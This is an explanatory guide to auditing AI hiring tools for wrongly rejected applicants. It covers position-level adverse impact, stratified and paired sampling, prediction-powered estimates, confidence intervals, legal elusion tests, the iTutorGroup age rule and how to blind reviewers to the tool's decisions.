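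The pooled ratios all looked unremarkable, but when the researchers tested positions one at a time, 136 of 772 showed adverse impact against Black applicants, and 82 still did after the correction. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 47 of 883. Black applicants had submitted 39,986 applications to the positions with adverse impact against them, about 26% of all their applications. If the tool had recommended them at the same rate as the most-selected group, another 11,513 of those applications would have gone forward.

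Pooling hides the pattern because results for different jobs can cancel out. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Here is how that example might look with made-up numbers.

| | White applicants sent forward | Black applicants sent forward | Black rate ÷ white rate |
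|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 100 of 200 (50%) | 120 of 200 (60%) | 1.20 |
| Finance job | 100 of 200 (50%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 200 of 400 (50%) | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 0.95 |

The finance job fails both parts of the test, with a ratio of 0.70 and a z of about 3. If only 20 people from each group had applied, with the same selection rates, z would be about 1 and the difference could easily be due to chance. An employer with many requisitions that each draw few applicants may therefore have to combine data from several weeks, or from several requisitions that use the same model and criteria.

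Combining jobs only because they are in the same field can hide adverse impact in individual positions. In the pymetrics data, the combined ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, just above the 0.8 threshold, yet 8 of the 48 positions tested showed adverse impact after the correction. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group with a combined ratio below 0.8, which was the case for both Black and Asian applicants.

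Pooling requisitions can hide wrong rejections in the same way, so the employer should treat them as separate strata where it can. With 40 requisitions and 60 readings a week, it could read ten applications from each of six requisitions every week and cover all 40 in about seven weeks. But a vacancy may close before its turn comes, so it would be better to start with the requisitions that have the most rejections or the lowest ratios, and keep a small random sample from the rest. In the pymetrics data, about a quarter of the affected positions accounted for 80% of the adverse impact on applications from Black applicants, so a few large requisitions may deserve most of the attention.

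Selection rates can't show whether rejected applicants were suitable. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicant quality, so they could not say how many of the missing recommendations were mistakes. About 62% of applicants had not reported belonging to one of the four racial groups studied, so the researchers expect that they undercounted adverse impact.

An employer can fill this gap by reading rejected applications. In the finance example, the tool rejected 130 Black and 100 white applicants. Suppose reviewers read 50 applications from each group and find five wrong rejections among the Black applicants and one among the white applicants. Scaled to all the rejections in each group, those counts give estimates of 13 Black and 2 white applicants wrongly rejected. Reinstating that many would raise the selection rates to 41.5% and 51%, and the ratio from 0.70 to 0.81. The tool's mistakes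 would then account for much of the difference in selection rates, although counts of five and one are too small to confirm this without several more weeks of reading.

If the reviewers find almost no wrong rejections in either group, the gap between them comes from the standard or from differences between the applicants, and the reviewers can't tell which from the sample. Reviewers who correctly apply a standard with an unnecessary requirement will approve every rejection it causes, so the employer would have to examine whether each requirement is necessary.

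### Reading near the cut-off or following a suspicion

Many employers would start with applicants who only just missed the cut-off. They are the rejected applicants most likely to be suitable, and reading their applications is a sensible way to decide whether the cut-off is too high. It also catches some rejections caused by chance variation in the score. But if employers read only these applications, the results don't apply to the rest of the pool, just as when they interview only near-misses. In the three-band example, applying the top band's rate of 15% to all 1,600 rejections would give an estimate of 240 suitable people instead of 85.

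Reviewers can also pick applications that look suspicious, such as a CV from which the software extracted almost no text or a low-scoring applicant who seems to meet every requirement. This finds more wrong rejections per hour than reading applications at random, so it is a good way to reinstate people and to investigate a known fault. If reviewers find 12 wrong rejections among 40 suspicious applications, the employer knows the tool made at least 12 mistakes, but not how many it made among the applications that raised no suspicion.

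Farahat's study shows how misleading it can be to check only the records a model selects. His model missed 55% of the remote postings, but it would have easily passed the usual check, which is to read some of the selected records and count how many are right. It wrongly flagged under 1% of non-remote postings overall, and most of those turned out to be remote when someone read them.

The model caught postings that mentioned remote work near the top but missed those that mentioned it once in a long description, so the postings it missed were about twice as long. A tool that reads CVs could likewise overlook a licence mentioned only on the second page. An employer that built its list of warning signs from applications the tool had handled correctly might never look at the long CVs where this happens.

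An employer can review all the rejections it finds suspicious and still estimate the total number of wrong rejections if it treats the suspicious ones as a separate stratum. Suppose 40 of 1,600 rejections look suspicious, and the employer reads all 40 and finds that 12 were wrong. It then reads a random 40 of the other 1,560, so each represents 39 applications, and finds two more wrong rejections. Its estimate is 12 + 2 × 39 = 90 wrong rejections, or 5.6% of the total. Pooling the 80 readings without weighting them would give a rate of 17.5%, more than three times as high.

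### Paired test applications

A paired test uses two applications that are identical except for one detail. If the tool scores them differently, the cause is either that detail or random variation in the tool. To study discrimination, researchers have long sent employers matched CVs with different names, a method known as a correspondence audit. Castleman and colleagues built pairs that differed in qualifications. An employer can use the same approach to test the effect of a file format, a date format or the answer to a knockout question.

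Paired tests are especially useful when a vendor changes its model. The mix of real applicants differs from week to week, so a rise in wrong rejections could come from a change in who applied. To rule this out, the employer can run a fixed set of test applications before and after the model changes and compare the outcomes. If the tool is deterministic, as the pymetrics models are, any difference in scores means that the system has changed. If the tool can give the same application different scores, the employer needs to run the set several times on each version. The employer can also put last month's real applications through the new version and read the ones that only the new version rejects.

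Writing the test applications by hand is slow. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) proposes using language models to write them, so that an employer can repeat the test whenever it retrains a tool. Most of the authors work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup. They first generate neutral CVs, some suited to the job and some not, and then make versions that each add one signal of gender, age, place of residence, language or disability. Including unsuitable candidates lets an employer check whether a signal wrongly promotes people as well as whether it wrongly demotes them.

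They illustrated the method with 100 base candidates, five jobs and ten versions of each candidate, including a neutral one. For every version, the changes in score and the share of candidates who kept their place near the top stayed within their limits. But the measures of ranking quality and of how far candidates moved in the ranking both gave some borderline results, including one for the neutral version. The neutral version contained no demographic signal, so its borderline result must have another cause, which is why a paired test needs a neutral comparison.

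A language model asked to add a sign of disability to a CV may also make the candidate sound less qualified, and the test would then measure the wrong difference. Hand-written CVs mostly avoid this risk. Yashwant and colleagues also recommend using models from different families to write the CVs and to score them, because a model may give higher scores to CVs written in its own style.

Changing a name or an address on an application reveals only the proxies that somebody thought to test. The pymetrics tools scored gameplay that contained no overt demographic information, so swapping names on a CV would not have revealed the disparities in their outcomes. The company also tried to remove bias from each model, and an earlier study that it funded had found that the seven models inspected were constrained in training to avoid adverse impact. Bommasani and colleagues still found disparities when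 they examined the outcomes of real applicants position by position.

A change of outcome in a paired test doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, had language models assess 540 synthetic interview answers, grouped in sets of three that expressed the same evidence in different words. A stability rule withheld a recommendation when the three versions didn't all get the same result. In the final test, it withheld 11 recommendations that would otherwise have stood, 10 of which matched the reference answer. The reference answers came from AI-assisted annotation with no independent human check, so this is weak evidence about accuracy, but it suggests that a tool can be unstable on cases it originally got right.

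Paired tests also cannot estimate the wrong-rejection rate, because the share of pairs that expose a fault depends on which pairs the employer chose to write.

### Using a second model to read every rejection

A second model could read all 1,600 rejections and flag those that seem to meet the written standard. This costs much less than having people read them, but the model's count will be wrong if it keeps making the same kind of mistake, however many applications it reads. Farahat used his model's labels to estimate the pay gap between remote and other jobs, and the uncorrected estimate was nearly 40% too low. When he repeated the analysis on 200 samples as large as the original, none of the 95% confidence intervals contained the true gap.

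Prediction-powered inference combines the model's verdicts on many cases with human verdicts on a smaller random sample. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a way to calculate valid confidence intervals without assuming anything about how the model works. The simplest version averages the model's verdicts on the unread cases, then corrects that average by the average difference between the human and model verdicts in the sample. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) adds that the model must be independent of the sample used to correct it. An employer therefore shouldn't use this week's human verdicts both to train the second model and to correct it.

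Suppose people read a random 100 of the 1,600 rejections. The second model flags 10 of the 100 as wrong rejections. The reviewers agree with four of those flags and find one wrong rejection that the model missed, so they count five in total. The model's rate in the sample was therefore 10% when the reviewers' was 5%, which is 5 percentage points too high. Among the 1,500 unread applications, the model flags 180, or 12%. Subtracting the 5 points gives a corrected estimate of 7%, or 112 of the 1,600 rejected applicants.

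The reviewers' sample alone would give 5%, or 80 people, and in this case it is the more precise of the two. The standard error is about 2.2 percentage points for the human sample and 2.7 for the corrected estimate, because the model's many false flags add more noise than information. *PPI++* (2023) identifies this weakness in the original method and fixes it by adjusting how much the estimate relies on the model. With a weight λ on the model, the estimate becomes

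λ × (model's rate among unread cases) + (reviewers' rate in the sample − λ × model's rate in the sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original correction, and setting it to 0 gives the human sample alone. In the example the best value is about 0.4, which gives 0.4 × 12% + (5% − 0.4 × 10%) = 5.8%, or 93 people, with a standard error of about 1.9 points. A human sample alone would need about 135 applications to be this precise, so using the second model spares the reviewers about 35 readings. As *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains, the estimate remains unbiased for any fixed λ even if the model is biased.

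Reviewers can also use the second model's flags to choose which applications to read. In the example, it flagged 190 applications and left 1,410 unflagged. If reviewers read a random 38 of the flagged applications, each represents 5, and if they read a random 47 of the others, each represents 30. Finding 15 wrong rejections in the first group and one in the second would give an estimate of 75 + 30 = 105 wrongly rejected people. The reviewers would find 16 people to reinstate by reading only 85 applications, compared with five in the simple random sample of 100. But they need to keep reading unflagged applications, because otherwise they would never find the wrong rejections that the second model doesn't flag.

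The danger is greatest when both models miss the same things. The pymetrics models tended to reject the same people. By contrast, Bommasani and colleagues found that the results of an earlier study, which sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large American firms, closely matched what independent decisions would produce. In a simulation, pymetrics applicants needed 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Some of the shared rejections may have been correct. The researchers note that models from different companies can reject the same people if they share training data or an underlying model, so buying the second model from another vendor may not be enough.

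Suppose the software that extracts text from CVs loses the second page of 16 applications from suitable people, and both models use the extracted text. The second model will flag none of the 16, so reviewers who read only flagged applications will never see them. A weekly random sample of 100 rejected applications will include at least one of the 16 about two weeks in three, so over many weeks the human correction will account for them. The correction works only if reviewers open the file the applicant sent. If they read the extracted text instead, they too will conclude that the applicant lacks the qualification, and the correction will be zero.

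## How many applications to review, and how often

A random sample of any size gives an unbiased estimate of the wrong-rejection rate, but a small sample can be far off in any one week. How many applications to read depends on how high a rate the employer wants to be able to rule out, and how often to read them depends mostly on how many people it is willing to see rejected before it notices a fault.

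### What a clean sample rules out

Suppose reviewers read 60 random applications from the week's 1,600 rejections and find nothing wrong. The tool may still be rejecting suitable people. If a share p of the rejections are wrong, each application they draw has a 1 − p chance of being a correct rejection, and the chance that all n of them are correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

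(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. If reviewers read 60 rejected applications and find no wrong rejections, the limit is 4.9%, or 78 of the 1,600 people. A tool that wrongly rejected 78 people in the running example would lose about a quarter of the suitable applicants, so a week with no wrong rejections found is weaker evidence than it looks.

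| Readings, all clean | Upper limit on the wrong-rejection rate | People in a pool of 1,600 | Lowest plausible recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 4.9% | 78 | 75% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 47 | 84% |
| 179 | 1.7% | 27 | 90% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 16 | 94% |

The last column assumes, as before, that 240 suitable people went forward. The formula assumes a very large pool. When the sample is a sizeable part of the pool, the exact calculation requires slightly fewer readings, and about 272 clean readings from a pool of 1,600 would be enough to rule out a rate of 1%.

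A sample of 299 with no wrong rejections would be hard to get with a very good tool. If the true rate were 0.5%, the sample would still include at least one wrong rejection about 78% of the time. An employer that insists on ruling out a 1% rate will therefore usually fail, even if its tool meets that target.

### Three wrong rejections in sixty

Three wrong rejections in a sample of 60 give an estimated wrong-rejection rate of 5%. The exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from 1.0% to 13.9%. A sample of 60 would contain three or more wrong rejections only 2.5% of the time if the true rate were 1.0%, and three or fewer only 2.5% of the time if it were 13.9%.

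In a pool of 1,600, the interval runs from 17 to 223 wrongly rejected people, so recall could be as high as about 93% (240 / 257) or as low as about 52% (240 / 463). The employer can't tell from one week's sample whether its tool finds nearly all the suitable applicants or only about half.

The choice of formula also affects the answer. Introductory textbooks usually give the normal approximation, which for an observed rate r is

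r ± 1.96 × √[r(1 − r)/n]

The Wilson interval is a better approximation. It includes every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed one.

| Wrong rejections found | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 60 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 6.0% | 0% to 6.0% |
| 3 in 60 | −0.5% to 10.5% | 1.7% to 13.7% | 1.0% to 13.9% |
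| 12 in 240 | 2.2% to 7.8% | 2.9% to 8.5% | 2.6% to 8.6% |

For 3 in 60 the normal approximation gives an impossible lower limit, and its upper limit, which should worry the employer more, is over three points too low. For a clean sample it gives no uncertainty at all. (The other two intervals reach 6.0% for a clean sample, compared with 4.9% under the rule of three, because they allow for a 2.5% chance of error at each end.)

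This mistake turns up in official statistics. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Supporting Statement B* describes how states check the accuracy of unemployment insurance decisions. In the 2023 reporting year, Delaware completed only nine of 155 investigations into one type of denial and found no errors. The published table gives its error rate as 0.00%, plus or minus 0.00%. Under the exact calculation, the error rate could still be as high as 28%, even if those nine cases were chosen at random from the 155.

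Lilith Bat-Leah, an e-discovery specialist, also warns against the normal approximation in ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation (Part I)*. She prefers Wilson intervals but uses Clopper–Pearson when she wants a conservative range. Either is fine for a weekly review if the employer picks one before seeing any results. Clopper–Pearson intervals are slightly too wide on average, but that is probably better than too narrow when estimating how many people a tool may be wrongly rejecting.

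### Pooling several weeks

If reviewers keep finding wrong rejections at the same 5% rate, reading four times as many applications roughly halves the width of the interval. The employer can do this without extra weekly work by combining the samples from several weeks.

| Period | Read | Found wrong | 95% interval | Wrongly rejected per week | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 60 | 3 | 1.0% to 13.9% | 17 to 223 | 52% to 93% |
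| Four weeks | 240 | 12 | 2.6% to 8.6% | 42 to 137 | 64% to 85% |
| Thirteen weeks | 780 | 39 | 3.6% to 6.8% | 57 to 108 | 69% to 81% |

After a month, the employer knows that the tool is probably rejecting between 15% and 36% of suitable applicants. This range is still wide, but it rules out a recall of 90%.

Simple addition works only if the weeks have similar numbers of rejections. Suppose reviewers find 3 wrong rejections in 60 in a week with 1,600 rejections, then 6 in 60 in a quiet week with 400. Adding the samples gives 9 / 120, or 7.5%. But the first week's result represents about 80 people and the second week's about 40, so the rate across both weeks is 120 / 2,000, or 6%. The Department of Labor's method corrects for this by treating each week as a stratum. If week h has N_h rejections, a sample of n_h and an observed rate r_h, and N is the total number of rejections, then

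pooled rate = Σ N_h r_h / N

standard error = √[Σ N_h² r_h(1 − r_h)/(n_h − 1)] / N

In this example the standard error is 2.4 percentage points. If a week has only one completed case, n_h − 1 is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so the U.S. Department of Labor merges such weeks with others. When a state skips its sample for some weeks, the department adds a footnote that the estimate doesn't cover the whole period. An employer whose reviewers miss a week should add a similar footnote, since nobody has checked the people the tool rejected that week.

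Pooling also assumes that the tool did not change. Suppose four weekly samples of 60 contain 1, 1, 1 and 9 wrong rejections. The total is again 12 in 240, with an interval of 2.6% to 8.6%. That is a reasonable estimate of the month's average, but 15% of the sampled rejections in the last week were wrong, so the employer can learn almost nothing from the average about the tool it is now using. Reviewers should plot each week's count as well as the total, record which version of the tool made each decision, and start a new total whenever the version, the cut-off or the criteria change. Vendors don't always announce updates, so these steps will not catch every change.

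### Faults that affect a small group

A random sample can easily miss a fault that affects only one job or a small group of applicants. Suppose a fault rejects everyone in a group that makes up 2% of the rejected pool, or 32 of the 1,600. A random sample of 60 will include 1.2 of them on average, but about 30% of the time it will include none (0.98⁶⁰ ≈ 0.30). The chance of missing the group falls to about 9% after two weekly samples and 3% after three.

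Those odds are optimistic, because reviewers will object only when a suitable person has been rejected. In the running example, 320 of the 2,000 applicants, or 16%, are suitable. If the group has the same share, only about 5 of its 32 members are wrong rejections, and the others look like people any sound tool would reject. A weekly sample of 60 will then miss all five about 83% of the time. Even after four weeks, there is nearly an even chance that reviewers have seen none of the group's wrong rejections.

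The employer also can't conclude much about a small group from the few cases it sees. Four weeks of random sampling will include about five people from this group. If all five were correctly rejected, the group's wrong-rejection rate could still be as high as 45%. With twenty correct rejections out of twenty, that limit would fall to 14%. If the employer samples the group separately, it can read all 32 of the group's applications in a week with about half its usual effort.

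### The elusion test in legal document review

Lawyers have argued about this sort of sampling for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over every relevant document it holds. When there are hundreds of thousands of documents to search, it can use software to rank them and stop reading at some point, a practice called technology-assisted review (TAR). To check for relevant documents they missed, lawyers read a random sample of those nobody plans to review or hand over. This elusion test estimates the elusion rate, the share of those documents that are relevant, which corresponds to the wrong-rejection rate for applicants.

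Many lawyers use a sample of about 383 documents, which review software suggests for "95% confidence and a 5% margin of error". In ACEDS's *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR*, Bat-Leah shows why this number can mislead. Suppose 100,000 documents remain unread and a sample of 383 contains five relevant ones. The interval for the elusion rate, the share of unread documents that are relevant, is then about 0.4% to 3%, or 400 to 3,000 documents. Recall is between 91% and 99% if the lawyers have already found 30,000 relevant documents, but between 57% and 91% if they have found only 4,000.

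Her remedy is to start from the lowest acceptable recall. In hiring terms, if S suitable people go forward, the tool rejects R people and the employer wants recall of at least t, then the highest acceptable wrong-rejection rate is

m = S(1/t − 1)/R

For 4,000 documents found, 100,000 unread and a target of 75%, m is 1.33%. The sample then has to be large enough for the upper limit of the interval to fall below m, which depends on how high a rate e the lawyers expect to find. With the Wilson interval the sample size is about

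n = 1.96² × m(1 − m)/(m − e)²

Bat-Leah expects 0.65% and arrives at 1,078 documents, of which no more than seven may be relevant.

For the running example, a target recall of 75% gives m = 240 × (1/0.75 − 1)/1,600 = 5%. An employer that expects a wrong-rejection rate of 1% needs about 115 readings, or two weeks' work, to confirm that it meets the target. At an expected rate of 2.5% it needs about 292, or five weeks' work, and at 4% about 1,825, or more than seven months of weekly samples. When the expected rate is close to the 5% limit, confirmation takes so many readings that the employer may do better to fix the tool than to keep measuring.

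These sizes are also minimums. If the true rate of wrong rejections is the expected 2.5%, a sample of 292 will contain more than seven of them a little under half the time, and the tool will fail a test it should have passed. An employer that wants a better chance of a clear answer has to review more applications.

A more basic weakness of elusion tests is that they only look at what the software discarded. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest gives a hypothetical case with 5 million documents. People have read 1 million and marked 250,000 relevant, and an elusion test suggests that the 4 million unread documents contain another 80,000 relevant ones. On those figures, recall is 250,000 / 330,000, or 76%. But a check of the documents people had read shows that only 225,000 of the 250,000 were relevant, and that 300,000 of the documents they had marked irrelevant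 were relevant. Recall is then 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%.

Forrest also cites real cases. A 2024 comparison found several in which the elusion test estimated recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than sampling from all the documents did. In one, the estimates were 91% and 55%. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported a review in which an elusion sample implied 100% recall, while an expert who read a random sample of the whole collection without knowing the earlier decisions estimated 64%. None of the software's discarded documents in the elusion sample were relevant, but the people reading its suggestions had marked relevant documents as irrelevant. Courts in the Uber passenger assault litigation and the insulin pricing litigation have refused to accept elusion tests alone.

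Forrest has advised the plaintiffs' side in both of those cases, and the side that receives documents has an interest in stricter tests. Maura Grossman, who co-wrote the 2024 comparison, also wrote the protocol that courts now cite for sampling all the documents. But the arithmetic is the same whoever presents it, and it also applies to hiring. Suppose someone checks the interviewers' decisions in the running example and finds that 24 of the 240 people they judged suitable were unsuitable, and 40 of the 160 they judged unsuitable were suitable. Including the 80 the tool wrongly rejected, there were 216 + 40 + 80 = 336 suitable applicants. Only 216 of them got through the whole process, a recall of 64%. The tool itself sent forward 256 of the 336, or 76%, which is about what the employer thought. A weekly sample of rejected applications can support a claim about the screening tool, but a claim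 about the whole hiring process also requires sampling the people whom interviewers and recruiters turned down later.

### Why 10% is a poor rule

Reviewing 10% of rejections gives large employers more work than they need and small ones too little information. If a requisition has 40 rejections, a 10% sample is four applications. Even if all four were rejected correctly, the employer can't rule out that 20 of the 40 were rejected wrongly. With 16,000 rejections, the employer would have to read 1,600 applications. If none of those were rejected wrongly, the upper limit on the error rate would be below 0.2%, which is more precision than most employers could use.

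The number of applications the reviewers read matters far more than the share of the pool they make up. For example, in 2023 the unemployment insurance programs in Maine and Michigan investigated nearly the same number of "nonseparation" denials, which are refusals for reasons such as not being available for work, although Michigan had 28 times as many such denials in total.

| | Denials | Investigated | Share investigated | Found improper | 95% margin |
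|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maine | 12,530 | 146 | 1.2% | 12.3% | ±5.0 points |
| Michigan | 348,068 | 151 | 0.04% | 9.8% | ±4.6 points |
| All states | 3,296,361 | 7,726 | 0.2% | 12.9% | ±0.7 points |

Each state has to investigate at least 150 cases a year for each of three types of denial, so its weekly samples contain only about three of each. Investigators try to contact the claimant, the employer and anyone else with relevant information. The U.S. Department of Labor currently puts the reporting burden at 10.2 hours, a figure its *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Operations Handbook* (2009) gives per investigation. An employer whose reviewers spend ten minutes on an application could read 60 in that time. But an investigation can uncover facts missing from the original file, which reading rejected CVs can't do. According to the department's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology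 and Program Description*, investigators completed about 98% of their denial cases in 2024 but did not interview the claimant in 41% to 56% of them, depending on the type.

Between 9% and 19% of all denials over the past ten years were improper, according to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), a guide for people who want to use the data. The rate varies widely between states. In 2023, about half of the claimants Connecticut denied for insufficient earnings were denied improperly (±10 percentage points), compared with 1.4% in Indiana.

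A year's sample can also help to locate a fault. O'Rourke breaks down the 134 cases that California investigated where the state had denied a claim because of low earnings. The overall rate of improper denials was 26%, which would not by itself show the state where to look. In the 95 cases where the agency had not recalculated the claimant's entitlement after its first decision, fewer than 2% of the denials were improper. In the 39 where it had, the rate was 81% or 90%, depending on whether the agency had also looked at a different period of earnings. Weighted to represent the whole state, the recalculated claims made up 28% of the denials and about 95% of the improper ones. Recalculation may not be the cause, since the agency may have recalculated the hardest cases.

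A sample of three cases a week can't give an early warning, and the programme isn't designed to provide one. The department's standard is for states to finish 85% of denial cases within 90 days. It considered sampling less often but rejected the idea because claims are highly seasonal, so a sample drawn at one time of year would not represent the rest. Weekly samples can also be combined to study any period. Both reasons apply to hiring, where autumn applicants for a graduate intake may differ a lot from summer applicants for temporary jobs. The programme is a good model for drawing a sample and calculating a rate, but an employer that wants to catch faults quickly needs to review more cases each week and finish much sooner.

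American laboratories that examine cervical smears must rescreen at least 10% of the slides they first read as negative. If they choose that 10% at random, even a perfect second reading will find only about one in ten of the abnormal slides they missed. The alternative is rapid review, in which someone looks briefly at every negative slide. If rapid review caught only three in ten of the missed abnormal slides, it would still find three times as many as a perfect second reading of a random 10%.

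An employer has the same choice. A 30-second look at each of 1,600 rejected applications takes about 13 hours, compared with ten hours for 60 careful readings. If the quick look caught 30% of the 80 wrong rejections, it would find 24 people to reinstate, while the careful readings would find about three. The 30% is an assumption, and perhaps a generous one. To estimate how many people the quick look had missed, the employer would also need to read a random sample of the remaining applications carefully. The manager in the ICO's case study, who glanced at the red candidates before rejecting them, was in effect doing a quick review of every low scorer. A quick look works best for obvious faults, such as a blank file.

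Employers that reject few applicants can review every rejected application instead of a sample. Reading 50 a week takes about eight hours, and the results have no sampling error.

### How soon a sample would have exposed an age rule

The iTutorGroup case gives an idea of how quickly random reading finds a serious fault. According to the EEOC (2022), the company, which hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China, programmed its application software in 2020 to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The software turned down more than 200 qualified applicants. The company denied the allegations, according to the trade publication HR Dive, but agreed to pay $365,000. The court approved the settlement on 8 September 2023, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. iTutorGroup, Inc*.

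About 200 of those people applied in March and April 2020, or roughly 23 a week, according to the law firm Seyfarth. A reviewer could have recognised that these rejections were wrong because the only qualification for the job was a bachelor's degree, as the lawyers Karasik, Maatman and Schaller point out. The total number of people the company rejected isn't public, so we have to assume what share of them were rejected because of the age rule.

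If reviewers had read 60 random rejections a week, they might have seen one qualified 58-year-old in the sample as an isolated error, but three would probably have made someone check what those applicants had in common.

| Age rule's share of rejections | Total rejections per week | Chance that one week's sample includes anyone affected | Weeks for a 90% chance of seeing three | People the rule has rejected by then |
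|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 230 | 99.8% | 1 | 23 |
| 5% | 460 | 95% | 2 | 46 |
| 2% | 1,150 | 70% | 5 | 115 |
| 1% | 2,300 | 45% | 9 | 207 |

If the rule accounted for a tenth of all rejections, weekly reading would almost certainly have exposed it in the first week or two. If it accounted for only 1%, reviewers might have needed the whole two months, by which time the software would have rejected everyone in the case. The table's figures also depend on reviewers being able to see the applicants' ages or dates of birth. Without that information, reviewers would notice that something was wrong but might take longer to work out what.

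Other checks would have found the fault faster. One applicant was rejected immediately when she applied with her real date of birth. About a day later she applied again with the same details but a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. That single paired test was enough to reveal the fault. Anyone who read the rule in the software would have found it without a test, and a count of outcomes by age would have shown that no woman over 55 ever got through. Reading applications at random is slower, but it would have worked even if nobody had suspected age.

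### Weekly, daily or batch by batch

Reading 780 applications at the end of a quarter gives the same precision as reading 60 a week for 13 weeks, if the reviewers draw them from the whole quarter. But a fault that starts just after a quarterly review can run for three months before anyone looks, and at iTutorGroup's rate of 23 people a week it would reject about 300. iTutorGroup could have screened all its applicants from March and April 2020 between two quarterly reviews. Many of the vacancies would also have closed by the time the reviewers found someone to reinstate.

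An employer can split its 60 weekly readings into 12 each working day with little extra work, but it is likely to find a fault sooner only if the fault is large. If an update on Monday morning raises the wrong-rejection rate from 5% to 15%, reviewers will have read 36 applications by Wednesday evening, with a 92% chance that at least three are wrong rejections. The tool is wrongly rejecting about 48 people a day, so stopping it then instead of on Friday evening would prevent nearly 100 wrong rejections.

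Daily results are nearly useless for detecting a smaller fault. If the error rate rises from 5% to 10%, the expected number of wrong rejections in 12 daily readings rises only from 0.6 to 1.2, a difference nobody could detect on most days. The expected count rises from 3 to 6 over a week and from 12 to 24 over four weeks. Employers with enough reviewers can therefore read applications every day and judge the ordinary error rate from weekly and four-week totals. Daily reading is most worthwhile in the first week after a change to the tool, when a sudden large fault is most likely. For an employer with one part-time reviewer, who might skip daily reviews, a fixed day each week is more realistic.

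Some employers reject applicants in batches. A company may close applications for a graduate scheme on a Friday and score them all over the weekend, so a review the following week would come after every rejection notice has gone out. It makes more sense to review the batch before sending the notices. Two people can read 60 applications in a day, and if they find a fault, the employer can correct it before anyone receives a wrong answer or loses an interview place to someone else.

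An employer that rejects people every day can get much the same benefit by holding each week's notices until the reviewers have finished. Some applicants will then wait up to a week longer to hear that they didn't get an interview. But few expect an answer within seconds, even if the tool decided that quickly, and the delay means that applicants never receive the wrong rejections the reviewers find.

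## Keeping the reviewers' judgement independent of the tool

The estimates so far assume that every reviewer's verdict is correct. Real reviewers miss some wrong rejections and object to some sound ones, and if they can see what the tool decided, they may simply agree with it. Reading more applications makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct these errors. The employer has to hide the tool's decisions from the reviewers and then measure the mistakes they still make.

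The work goes in this order:

1. A coordinator who won't be reading draws the sample and removes the score, rank, colour code, decision and recruiters' notes from each application.
2. The coordinator mixes in some applications that the tool sent forward and a few seeded cases, which are applications with a known right answer, and shuffles the batch.
3. A reviewer applies the written standard to each application, notes the line that supports each point, and saves the verdict before opening the next one.
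4. A second person reads a share of the batch without seeing the first person's verdicts.
5. A third person settles the disagreements, still without knowing what the tool decided.
6. The coordinator then reveals the tool's decisions, and someone finds and records the cause of each wrong rejection.

A list sorted by score, a folder named "declined" or a summary written by the tool will hint at the tool's decision and can undo the effort to hide it from reviewers. The coordinator may also remove names and ages to limit the effect of the reviewers' own prejudices. But hiding ages makes an age-based rule like iTutorGroup's harder to spot, so the coordinator should keep lawfully held data on age, sex and race in a separate file and compare the groups after the reviewers have decided.

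### How far a visible recommendation sways people

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports a large University of Washington and Indiana University experiment on racially biased hiring advice. The researchers analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 Americans recruited from an online panel. Each participant had four minutes to read five CVs for a job and pick three people to interview. Four of the CVs were equally good, two from white men and two from Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth was for a different occupation and served as an attention check. Anyone who avoided it had to pick two candidates from one group and one from the other.

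Participants first chose candidates without advice, then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The moderately biased recommendations either matched the biases of three real language models or reversed them. The severely biased recommendations included both candidates from one group and neither from the other.

| AI advice | Picked mostly white candidates, high-status jobs | Picked mostly white candidates, low-status jobs |
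|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favours the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Severely favours the other group | 9% | 14% |

Biased advice shifted participants' choices from the no-advice rate, and seven of the eight shifts were statistically significant. Under moderate bias, participants favoured white candidates at almost the same rate as the AI did. Distrust gave limited protection. When severely biased advice for high-status jobs went against white candidates, participants who rated the advice as poor still moved about 45 percentage points towards it. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, although that analysis was exploratory.

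These figures probably overstate what would happen in a weekly review. The four candidates were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, whereas a reviewer can check whether a rejected applicant really lacks a forklift licence. Most participants were also not recruiters.

Professionals followed advice much less closely in an experiment that the European Commission's research centre ran in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals to choose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and paid them according to how well a chosen applicant had done on a task. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, the professionals chose that person only about 55% of the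 time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI's advice.

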